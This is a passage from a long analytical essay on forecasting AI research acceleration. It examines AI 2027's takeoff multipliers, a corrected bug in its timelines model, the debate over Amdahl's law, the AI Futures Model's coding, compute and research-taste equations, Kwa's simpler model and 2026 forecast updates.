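| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

The first row differs from the published figure because there is a 15% chance of no gap, and four years is the median only for runs with a gap. The median over all runs is about 3.4 years, for which the formula gives 0.34.

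The published medians add up to about nine months. The median date for superintelligence is nevertheless April 2028, thirteen months after the assumed arrival of the coder, because each gap can turn out far longer than its median but not far shorter. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to after 2100. (The supplement gives 56 years as the upper end for the second gap. That is probably a misprint for 5.6, since the formula gives 5.9 and the supplement's own table of dates has 2034 as the upper end for that milestone.)

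Each gap takes roughly five times as much human work as the one before. The calendar times still get shorter because the multiplier grows at least as fast as the work, first fivefold and then tenfold. The forecast of an accelerating takeoff therefore depends on guesses about both the work and the multipliers, but the simulation varies only the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland list using the same multipliers in every run as a limitation. Halving all four multipliers would double every time in the table.

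Outside forecasters seem to have expected much smaller speedups. Three professionals from the forecasting company FutureSearch put the second gap at 11.5 years of human work, well below AI 2027's 19, but expected it to last a full year. That implies an average speedup of about 12, compared with 64 in the simulation. The estimate of 12 is rough because it comes from dividing the medians of two separate answers, but it is below even the multiplier of 25 at which the gap begins.

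All of these durations also assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Lifland told AXRP that a fast takeoff is more likely if the coder arrives early, because an early date would suggest that AI needs relatively little compute and algorithmic progress to gain new abilities. If the coder arrives years later, the later milestones are probably further apart too. He also said that the takeoff forecast mostly explained the authors' reasoning. It helped them decide how far apart to place the milestones in the scenario, but they did not copy its output.

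### What the interpolation assumes

AI 2027 assumes that the multiplier rises along a smooth exponential curve between milestones, so each doubling within a gap takes the same amount of human work, about 1.7 years in the first gap. Because the curve doesn't represent individual tasks, no single unautomated task can keep the multiplier low until the end of the gap.

If AI instead learns to choose and interpret experiments last, and all at once, the multiplier stays at 5 until the company reaches the next milestone, and the first gap takes 0.8 years, twice as long. If this happens in all three gaps, the total rises from about 10 months to almost two years. At the other extreme, AI could gain nearly all the missing skill at the start of the first gap but still need years of human-equivalent work on some minor remainder, in which case the gap would take 0.16 years.

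A less extreme alternative is to assume that AI takes over the remaining research work at a steady rate and apply Amdahl's law. For the first gap, the multiplier becomes 5/((1 − x) + x/5), where x is the share of that work AI has taken over, because the finished AI does it five times as fast. Halfway across, the multiplier is 8.3 instead of 11, and the gap takes 0.48 years. Amdahl's law by itself therefore adds only a month, but an important skill that arrives late could add several months.

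The curve is also smooth only within each gap. Just before the superhuman AI researcher arrives, doubling the multiplier takes 1.7 years of human work, and just afterwards it takes 5.7. The jump comes from joining two gaps whose lengths AI 2027 estimates separately. Nothing in the supplement suggests that research becomes three times as hard at that point.

### An error in the companion model

AI 2027's timelines model, which forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, uses a similar interpolation. In Lifland's version, the multiplier rises from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 at that milestone. The model averages this multiplier with a rate of 1 for compute growth, which AI does not speed up.

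In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal extended the curve back to 2022. It gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Nikola Jurkovic, whose parameters titotal used, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. By titotal's calculation, the superhuman coder's multiplier would have to be only 1.17 for the same equation to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025.

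Lifland and his colleagues accepted the point. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), they explain that the code contained a bug. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from the multiplier, interpolate the remainder exponentially, and add the 1 back. Halfway to the milestone, this gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87,

whereas the code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The corrected multiplier can never fall below 1, however far back one runs the curve. Fixing the bug alone moved the model's median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Together with the other corrections that titotal and a second critic prompted, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

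The same correction hardly changes the takeoff forecast, because subtracting 1 makes almost no difference to a multiplier of 5, though it makes a large difference to a multiplier of 1.1. For the first gap, the correction lowers the halfway multiplier from 11.2 to 10.8 and increases the length from 0.40 to 0.41 years.

The choice of curve is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Lifland chose the corrected rule because he thinks that raising a speedup from X% to 2X% is about equally difficult for every X. The authors report that the corrected curve matches their estimates of past multipliers much better, but those estimates reach only 1.09, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Such estimates can be used to show that a curve is wrong near 1, as titotal did, but they are very weak evidence about how the multiplier would rise from 5 to 25.

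### A bet against Amdahl's law

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, objected to the size of AI 2027's multipliers. AI can compress a century of work into a year or so only if it speeds up nearly every part of the research process, and he thinks the supplement considers too few of those parts. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage large training runs and test models for safety. Newman expects the list to grow, because fields such as law or business planning may each need their own experts to produce training data and judge the results.

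Under Amdahl's law, even a small share of work that AI doesn't speed up would rule out the larger multipliers. If AI did everything else instantly, a multiplier of 25 would allow at most 4% of the original work to continue at the old pace, or about an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. A multiplier of 250 would allow about ten minutes, and 2,000 just over one minute. Newman calls this "pricing to perfection" and notes that in practice the law often starts to limit speedups when engineers try to make a system only twice as fast.

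Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagine an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, at a company whose researchers spend half their time carrying them out. If the AI picks experiments that are each worth three times as much, progress triples even if the company runs no more experiments than before. This exceeds the twofold speedup that Amdahl's law seems to allow, because that limit applies to how quickly the company can finish its present list of tasks, and better judgement would change which tasks are on the list.

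This is correct, and it means that nobody can infer a ceiling on progress from a breakdown of researchers' hours. It does not show that the gain from better choices is large enough. Newman replies that the example treats progress as the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, whereas real research has many parts that do not simply multiply. Brilliant experiments on model architecture may do little for a company that is short of good data on medical advice. He also expects AI to learn to choose experiments well only long after it has mastered coding, which may be too late to support the early multipliers.

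Newman changed his mind about part of this after the discussion under his article. He had proposed a case with 200 research activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI can't help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work continues at the old speed, and progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, answered that the definition of a superhuman AI researcher rules this case out, because such an AI does the whole job 30 times as fast as the best human. Even if it is only as good as people at those ten activities, and extra copies don't help, it still finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the cap on the speedup from 100 to 3,000 times.

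In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025), Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reaches each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover only the work of people with that job title, but AI 2027 uses the term to cover everything that researchers and engineers at the company do to make AI better at AI research. He now thinks milestones this broad may take longer to reach.

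The disagreement is then about the human-only years rather than the multipliers. If the last few skills double the first gap from 4 years of human work to 8, the calendar time doubles as well. The definition also doesn't cover the period between milestones. An AI that does 95% of a researcher's job superbly is not yet a superhuman AI researcher, and the remaining 5% can hold up progress as Newman described. The exponential curve leaves out this possibility, and fixing the multiplier at 5 is a simple way to include it.

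Lifland expects AI to acquire these skills more evenly than Newman does. A program that takes an hour to write is easy to check, but a coding project that takes months involves many vague decisions whose quality nobody can check along the way. An AI that can learn to do such projects has probably solved much of the problem of learning other kinds of research. But Newman concludes from the same argument that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level AI, and that researchers would have to build it without a superhuman coder's help. Both could be right, in which case the first gap would be short but would begin later.

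Collecting data from people is a further complication, which Lifland would treat separately from the progress multiplier, partly because researchers and engineers mostly do not collect this data themselves. A company could then have a multiplier of 25 by the supplement's definition and still wait months for doctors to grade its model's answers. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that synthetic data will ease this bottleneck, and Greenblatt expects that AI will eventually not need such data from people, but none of them has conclusive evidence.

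Greenblatt thinks experiment compute is a more serious limit than leftover tasks. He compares AI research with pure mathematics, which he assumes for simplicity needs no computing. A billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times as fast, would surely make progress more than a thousand times as fast, however varied the work. If AI research cannot speed up as much, the reason must be limited compute. He guesses that much better research taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful, but this estimate extrapolates from the differences between human researchers to far beyond the human range.

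Greenblatt thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high and its human-only times somewhat too long. These errors partly cancel, and he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than the supplement's, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Newman still finds the large multipliers hard to believe, although he says his intuition may be wrong. He wants to see how fast AI improves at messy work that is hard to grade, and he would like someone to list everything that goes into making a new model.

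Outsiders can partly track how broadly AI helps with research. Newman suggested in 2025 that strong gains on only a few tasks, with people still supervising closely, would be evidence against AI 2027. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are mixed, since AI writes most of the company's code but still needs close supervision on most research work.

### A pool of experiments

In early 2024, Lifland had tried an approach that deals with bottlenecks more directly. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a simulated company with ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment takes a set amount of time to design, program, run and analyze, and has an expected improvement in the efficiency of AI algorithms. The program draws these times and improvements at random from distributions in which a few values are much larger than the rest.

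A team picks an experiment, prepares it, and can start another while the first runs, up to three at a time. After the team analyses the results, the company's algorithms improve by the amount assigned to that experiment. Better algorithms and more compute then speed up design, programming and analysis on a schedule Lifland set by hand. They do not speed up the run itself, although better monitoring can end it early.

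Amdahl's law applies here without an assumed multiplier. If an experiment takes three weeks of human work and one week of computing, and AI reduces the human work to no time at all, the experiment still takes one week, a fourfold speedup. A team that runs experiments one at a time can then progress faster only by monitoring them better or making better choices.

The model also defines research taste concretely. A team with taste T looks at T experiments drawn at random and runs the one with the highest expected improvement per unit of working time. This helps more when the experiments differ more in value. If the logarithm of their value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (a lognormal distribution), the best of 10 experiments is typically worth 4.5 times as much as the median experiment, the best of 100 about 12 times, and the best of 1,000 about 24 times. With a standard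 deviation of 2, these figures become 20, 140 and 600.

Kokotajlo and Lifland argued against Amdahl's law that better choices of experiments can get around the other bottlenecks. Whether they can therefore depends largely on how much more valuable the best available experiments are than typical ones. With the narrower spread, even an AI that compares a thousand candidates typically finds an experiment worth only 24 times the median. A team that keeps picking the best experiments also leaves worse ones for later, so progress gets harder even without a separate assumption about diminishing returns.

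Lifland had no data on the real spread, and he tuned the constants so that a typical run without automation looked reasonable. He also gave all ten teams the same taste, which he planned to change. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the approach is promising, but they did not have time to explore it in detail, and AI 2027 used the exponential curve.

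## The AI Futures Model (December 2025 to 2026): coding, experiments and research taste modelled separately

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both AI 2027 forecasts with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The supplement had assigned a progress multiplier to each milestone and joined the milestones with a curve. The new model calculates the multiplier at every moment from the company's coding labour, its chips for experiments, and its skill at choosing which experiments to run.

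The old timelines model treated a speedup as permanent. If AI doubled the pace of software research and never sped it up further, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. The modellers had not noticed this assumption. The model also left out experiment compute, and its curve gave high multipliers long before AI could do all the coding.

Correcting these problems moved the forecast much later. With Lifland's median parameters, one version of the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to automation having a smaller effect before the milestone. Experiment compute, slower projected growth in chips and staff, and revised parameters account for about a year each.

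The supplement's estimate of how quickly research gets harder was also crude. The supplement worked backwards from a guess of how long people would need to get from the first milestone to the second. The new model instead has a separate parameter for how fast AI's research taste improves, estimated from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various other measures.

### Coding

As in Davidson's model, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute. An ordinary logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the model uses one with a ceiling of 105% and cuts it off at 100%. AI can then do all coding tasks at some finite level of effective compute.

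The extra five points matter near the end, because coding becomes fully automated at the point where an ordinary curve would have reached only 95%, with people still needed for the remaining 5%. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), calls the 105% ceiling somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project defends it, arguing that a ceiling of exactly 100% would unrealistically leave some important coding tasks that people always do better.

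Two estimates determine most of the curve: how much AI speeds up coding today, and the effective compute needed for an *Automated Coder*. An Automated Coder is an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. This milestone is weaker than the superhuman coder because it sets no minimum for the agents' speed or number.

The original version used METR's *time horizon* to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do them. The modellers extrapolated its growth and guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AI would need to handle tasks that take people a hundred years.

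The model then adds human and AI labour on each coding task i and combines the tasks with a CES function:

G(i) = H(i) + η(i)·A(i)

L = (∫ G(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2.

H(i) is the number of people on the task, A(i) is the computation used to run AI coders on it, and η(i) is the work each unit of that computation does. η(i) is zero until AI can do the task, and then grows as a power of effective compute. L is the company's total coding labour.

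The company divides people and AI among the tasks to make L as large as possible, so when AI takes over some people's tasks, they move to the remaining coding tasks. They never move from coding to choosing experiments, and doing so would have no benefit in the equations, because research taste is an average over the staff.

With ρ = −2, Davidson's bounds become 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)^1.5, where f is the automated share of coding only. Automating half the coding therefore multiplies coding labour by 2 to 2.8, and automating 90% multiplies it by 10 to 32.

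Finally, the model applies a parallelization penalty by taking the square root of L (λ = 0.5). The result is the company's serial coding labour, expressed as how fast a team of the original size would have to work to match it.

### Experiments

Serial coding labour and experiment compute together determine how much experimental work the company gets done:

X = [α·(K^ζ)^ρx + (1 − α)·(L^λ)^ρx]^(1/ρx).

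K is experiment compute, and all quantities are relative to a company without AI help. The exponent ζ is 0.65 because extra chips, like extra people, have diminishing returns when they work in parallel. The median ρx is −0.155, which makes chips and coders weak complements.

The weight α is derived from how fast research could go with unlimited coders and no additional chips. The modellers' 90% interval for that limit is 2 to 201 times the normal pace. Its geometric midpoint, 20, gives the α of 0.63 used in the examples below.

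With this α, a company that lost 90% of its experiment compute would keep 37% of its pace, close to the 40% that the AI 2027 supplement assumed. Eight times the serial coding labour would double X. This roughly matches Redwood Research's understanding that doubling progress in the model takes about eight times the labour, although Redwood is referring to all research labour and overall progress.

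The parameters are based on estimates of what human researchers would do with more chips or more coders. The simulation applies these parameters to a company with thousands of times its former coding labour. Very good AI coders at such a company might find ways to learn the same thing from smaller runs, in which case X would be too low.

### Research taste

The value of each experiment depends on research taste. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers, and that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. AI's taste grows as a power of effective compute, so each doubling of effective compute moves it up the human distribution by the same number of standard deviations.

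AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste T is the average across the remaining researchers and the AI. T rises only slightly until the AI has better taste than most of the staff.

| AI's research taste | Company's taste compared with human staff alone |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below the median researcher | 1.02 |
| Same as the median researcher | 1.12 |
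| One standard deviation above | 1.46 |
| Same as the best in a thousand | 3.4 |

Averaging people's research taste probably undervalues the best researchers, who also set the direction for everyone else. If AI mostly replaces weaker researchers who carry out someone else's plan, the early gain in taste may be even smaller than in the table. The modellers considered another way of combining people's taste but did not have time to add it.

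Extending the scale beyond the human range is more speculative. On this scale, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments worth 50 times as much, but nobody has observed a researcher like that. The modellers' survey of 12 people suggests that each standard deviation multiplies the value of experiments by about the same factor at the top of the human range as in the middle. The model also includes an upper limit on taste, but neither the survey nor the limit provides evidence about taste between the top of the human range and that limit.

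### From automated coding to a progress multiplier

Software efficiency S improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X,

where β measures how much harder progress gets as software improves. The progress multiplier compares this rate with the rate at which people alone would advance from the same S. The factor S^(1−β) cancels, so the multiplier is the gain in T times the gain in X.

Suppose a company has 100 coders, AI can do half of the coding tasks, and the AI labour on those tasks is worth another 1,000 coders. All 100 people move to the other half and double the output there, while output on each automated task rises twentyfold. Total coding labour becomes

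(0.5·20^−2 + 0.5·2^−2)^(−1/2) = 2.8

times its old level. The square root is 1.7, which raises X by a factor of 1.21. If AI's taste is one standard deviation below the median researcher's, the progress multiplier is 1.23. If software drives two-thirds of AI progress, overall progress is about 15% faster.

With the same staff and AI labour, Davidson's formula gives 4.6 times the research input and, after his parallelization penalty, 2.9 times the software progress. But his 50% automation covers all research tasks, while the 50% in the AI Futures Model covers only coding.

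The next table repeats the calculation with as much AI labour as the company can use on the automated tasks. It leaves out research taste and keeps the number of chips fixed.

| Coding tasks automated | Coding labour | Serial coding labour | Gain in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 32 | 2.9 |
| 100%, unlimited AI coders | unlimited | unlimited | 20 |

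Approaching the limit of 20 would take an enormous increase in coding labour. Even a millionfold increase, which the penalty reduces to a thousandfold, raises X only sixfold. Full automation of coding therefore does not produce a sudden jump by itself, because the company cannot run nearly enough AI coders.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding uplift reaches 32 at the Automated Coder milestone in the model's median case. It describes uplift both as a speedup for engineers and as a result of total coding labour, and the two readings differ by the parallelization penalty. X rises by a factor of 1.8 if 32 measures total labour, or 3.0 if it measures the engineers' speed. Adding an AI with the median researcher's taste makes the progress multiplier 2.0 or 3.3, respectively.

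Both values are below the supplement's guess of 5 for fully automated coding, mostly because the milestone is defined differently. The supplement's superhuman coder provides 30 times the speed and 30 times the number of workers. If the penalty applies only to the number of workers, serial coding labour rises to 30·√30, or 164 times its old level. X then rises 4.3-fold and, with the same gain in taste, the new equations give a multiplier of 4.8, close to the supplement's guess.

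The agreement depends on the limit for unlimited coders, which is uncertain. A 32-fold increase in coders' speed raises X by only a third if the limit is 2, but multiplies it by 5.5 if the limit is 201.

Applying the same formula to the later milestones gives the following progress multipliers.

| Milestone | 32 measures total coding labour | 32 measures coders' speed | Unlimited coding labour |
|---|---|---|---|
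| Automated Coder with median research taste | 2.0 | 3.3 | 22 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 6 | 10 | 68 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 83 | 140 | 930 |

The first two columns are low for the later milestones because coding labour would keep growing after the Automated Coder arrives. The last column is too high because no company has unlimited labour. The supplement's values of 25 and 250 for the two later milestones lie between these extremes. The values for the superintelligent researcher also leave out the model's upper limit on taste.

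### When better taste is enough to accelerate progress

The AI Futures Project expects research taste to drive most of the acceleration after full automation, because more coding labour adds little when chips are scarce. If coding labour and chips stop growing, and taste doubles m times whenever software efficiency (S) doubles, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β). Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, a condition the modellers call a taste-only singularity.

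Under the same assumptions, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the previous one. In the AI 2027 model this ratio was about 0.7, so each doubling was quicker than the last. In the median case of the December 2025 model it is 1.2, so taste alone cannot keep progress accelerating. However, the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they do so at least as sharply as in AI 2027.

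Takeoff can still be quick without a taste-only singularity, because the simulation also adds chips each year. Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy.

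The simulations that reach advanced AI early also tend to have fast takeoffs. Among those with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have an acceleration stronger than AI 2027's median. This correlation arises because some parameters control the effect of automation both before and after the milestone, and because the modellers assumed that fast progress in coding goes with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo is not sure that early arrival should go with faster takeoff, because if advanced AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

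### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to the time horizon. It has 33 parameters, and changing the one for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model for METR has eight parameters and one main equation:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the automated share of all AI research and development. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, which gives each of those tasks L/(1 − f) workers. The equation omits AI labour because Kwa assumes that it is always fast enough never to cause a delay. The factor 1/(1 − f) is the speedup that Amdahl's law gives for a very fast AI, and it is also Davidson's lower bound.

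Kwa's assumptions put the exponent α between about 0.1 and 0.35. At a central value of 0.21, automating 50%, 90% and 99% of research multiplies software progress by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.6. In the AI Futures Model, the same shares multiply X by 1.2, 1.8 and 2.9. The two rules therefore give nearly the same speedup for the same share, although Kwa's share covers all research and the AI Futures Model's covers coding.

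The two models diverge once coding is fully automated or AI's research taste exceeds that of most researchers. Kwa does not model taste separately, his f approaches 100% without reaching it, and he assumes that the underlying capability trend does not accelerate. He made these choices to be conservative, and regards his model as a forecast of when automation arrives rather than what follows.

Even so, his median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Most of his simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Changing labour's share of the exponents hardly moves the date, because compute and labour (through automation) both grow quickly and contribute to progress. The date is much more sensitive to how quickly software gets harder to improve and how much extra capability each step of automation requires.

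Kwa combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas rule. Lifland prefers a CES function that treats them as slight complements, because Cobb-Douglas would let infinite compute with a fixed staff produce infinitely fast progress. Kwa replies that infinite compute might allow almost any speed of progress once developers had used it to build superintelligence. He finds that the choice makes little difference in simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, because labour and compute grow at similar rates.

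### Changes from April to October 2026

The first revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mostly changed dates. Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

The August update changed how the model estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. As Kwa had suggested, the AI Futures Project began to use coding uplift, which became its preferred method. It kept the time horizon as an alternative and added AI companies' revenue as another.

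A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Using the full model's threshold of 32 instead of 20 delays that date by less than four months.

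The starting value matters more. Anthropic's staff surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 for an AI model from September 2025 and 4 for one the company began using internally in February 2026. A METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 would delay Kokotajlo's date by a year. The surveys probably overstate uplift, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated growth in uplift much less than its level.

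All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had made the estimates, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The August version also simulates the training run of the leading AI model. In the original, a better algorithm immediately made AI more capable. Now the company has to train a model with it first, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

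Early results from a benchmark of research taste had the opposite effect. Lifland raised the rate at which AI's taste improves by about a tenth and the ratio between the best and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Jaffe and Sherburn published the benchmark, *TasteVal*, in October 2026. An AI system designs experiments for eight research problems and interprets the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, writes the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. The benchmark measures taste by how much less chip time the AI needs than the best expert to reach the same score.

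The best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The frontier score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

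They describe this substitution as naive, and caution is warranted because the problems have quick feedback and clear scores, which is where AI does best. AI has become much quicker at matching a good researcher's result, but its final scores relative to the experts, regardless of chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The model's forecasts for superintelligence depend more on how far AI can surpass a good researcher's result than on how quickly it can match it.

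### The November estimate of 1.7

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold AI-driven speedup. They derived this from METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a pace between 1.3 and 3 times the baseline, which Mowshowitz (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

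The 1.7 agrees with splitting the acceleration in ratio terms, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Taking 80% of the additional pace would give 1.8.

The uncertainty in METR's inputs affects the result far more than the method of splitting them does. Splitting the acceleration the same way at each end of METR's range gives 1.2 and 2.4. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could support several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

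Speedups of this size also matter for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive, had assigned less than a 4% probability to an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7 by November. The equations above show why. If software accounts for half of progress, a speedup of 1.7 corresponds to a software multiplier of 2.4. That requires about ten times the serial coding labour, even if AI has the median researcher's taste. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift was 2, which raises X by less than 30%.

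Kwa's equation fits the estimate even less well. With α at 0.21, a software multiplier of 2.4 would mean that AI already does about 98% of research and development, a level Kwa did not expect until the 2030s. With α at 0.35, the top of his range, it would still mean 92%. Anthropic's figure of 26% for work done with only high-level supervision is far below both. That figure excludes the gains from closely supervised AI, but the gap is large enough to suggest that labour matters more than these values of α imply, that AI has improved the choice of experiments, or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

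Lifland and his colleagues ran the existing model with its usual random inputs and kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution to the pace of progress matched the estimate of 1.7 for November 2026. They did not set a new parameter to that value. In the median remaining simulation, AI has the median researcher's taste by September 2026, and a superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gives a later date, because the simulations that meet both conditions have slower growth.

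This procedure is reasonable when a model's equations are right and its inputs are uncertain. It works less well here because the surviving simulations come from the extreme end of the original distribution. If a missing factor in the equations caused the mismatch, filtering will select extreme values of the wrong parameters, which then affect every later date. The inputs that produce a large speedup today also tend to produce a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error but could not settle on one.

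The forecasters also made simpler forecasts that depend less on the model. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste linearly gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's measurements of the share of each task done by AI gives late 2027, and extrapolating self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

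### Objections to the updated forecast

The most important objection to the 1.7 figure is that extra experiment compute probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as a major cause, but a company can move chips to experiments without making its training runs larger. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli estimates, its contribution was below 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

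Such a shift would be hard to detect with the AI Futures Model because the model divides compute between training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. The modellers considered letting the simulated company choose the best division but gave this low priority, partly because it would complicate the equations. That low priority seems harder to justify now that so much depends on where the extra chips went.

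There is also evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This would favour a limit above 20 for research with unlimited coders, although a company that had recently received many more chips would also show few signs of a shortage.

Tadepalli raises a different objection to the forecast that AI may surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks soon after it surpasses AI researchers. Lifland and his colleagues give this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. METR studied only AI research, and progress in other fields may be delayed because AI companies lack the necessary data. The AI Futures Project describes the model's link between research ability and general ability as very rough. Acceleration at Anthropic is therefore much better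 evidence for a superhuman AI researcher than for anything beyond it.

Measurements of work inside AI companies challenge the coding forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google staff gave to AI. Real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

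This is a strong argument against using the time horizon to decide when AI can replace a coding staff, and the AI Futures Project had already reduced its reliance on that measure. It bears less on the November estimate, which starts from how fast capabilities improved. Both findings can be true if AI speeds up research considerably while people still divide the work into short tasks and check the results. The progress multiplier would then rise well before the automated share does, and waiting for AI to complete long projects on its own would be a poor way to detect the speedup.

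## Evidence on experiment compute and parallel labour

The AI Futures Model limits research with unlimited coders to about 20 times the normal pace, but the modellers' interval for that limit runs from 2 to 201. Most of this kind of uncertainty in takeoff models comes from the substitution parameter ρ (applied here to research labour and experiment compute) and the parallelization penalty λ.

### Davidson's ceiling on progress with fixed compute

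Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he describes as a rough research note, combines compute and research labour in a CES function, as his Full Takeoff Model did two years earlier. It holds compute at its present level while labour grows. Even with unlimited labour, software progress can then be at most α^(1/ρ) times as fast as it is now, where α is the weight on compute. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present pace. With ρ = −0.5, it is four times the present pace.

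The same function gives the pace for smaller increases in labour.

| ρ | Labour 10× | Labour 1,000× | Labour 100,000× | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | unlimited |

With ten times the labour, it hardly matters whether ρ is −0.5 or 0. Davidson thinks the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems too high, since the two values already give results that differ threefold at 1,000 times the labour.

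Economists' estimates of ρ for labour and machinery range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch expected an early slowdown based on one of these estimates, roughly −0.4 for American manufacturing. Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

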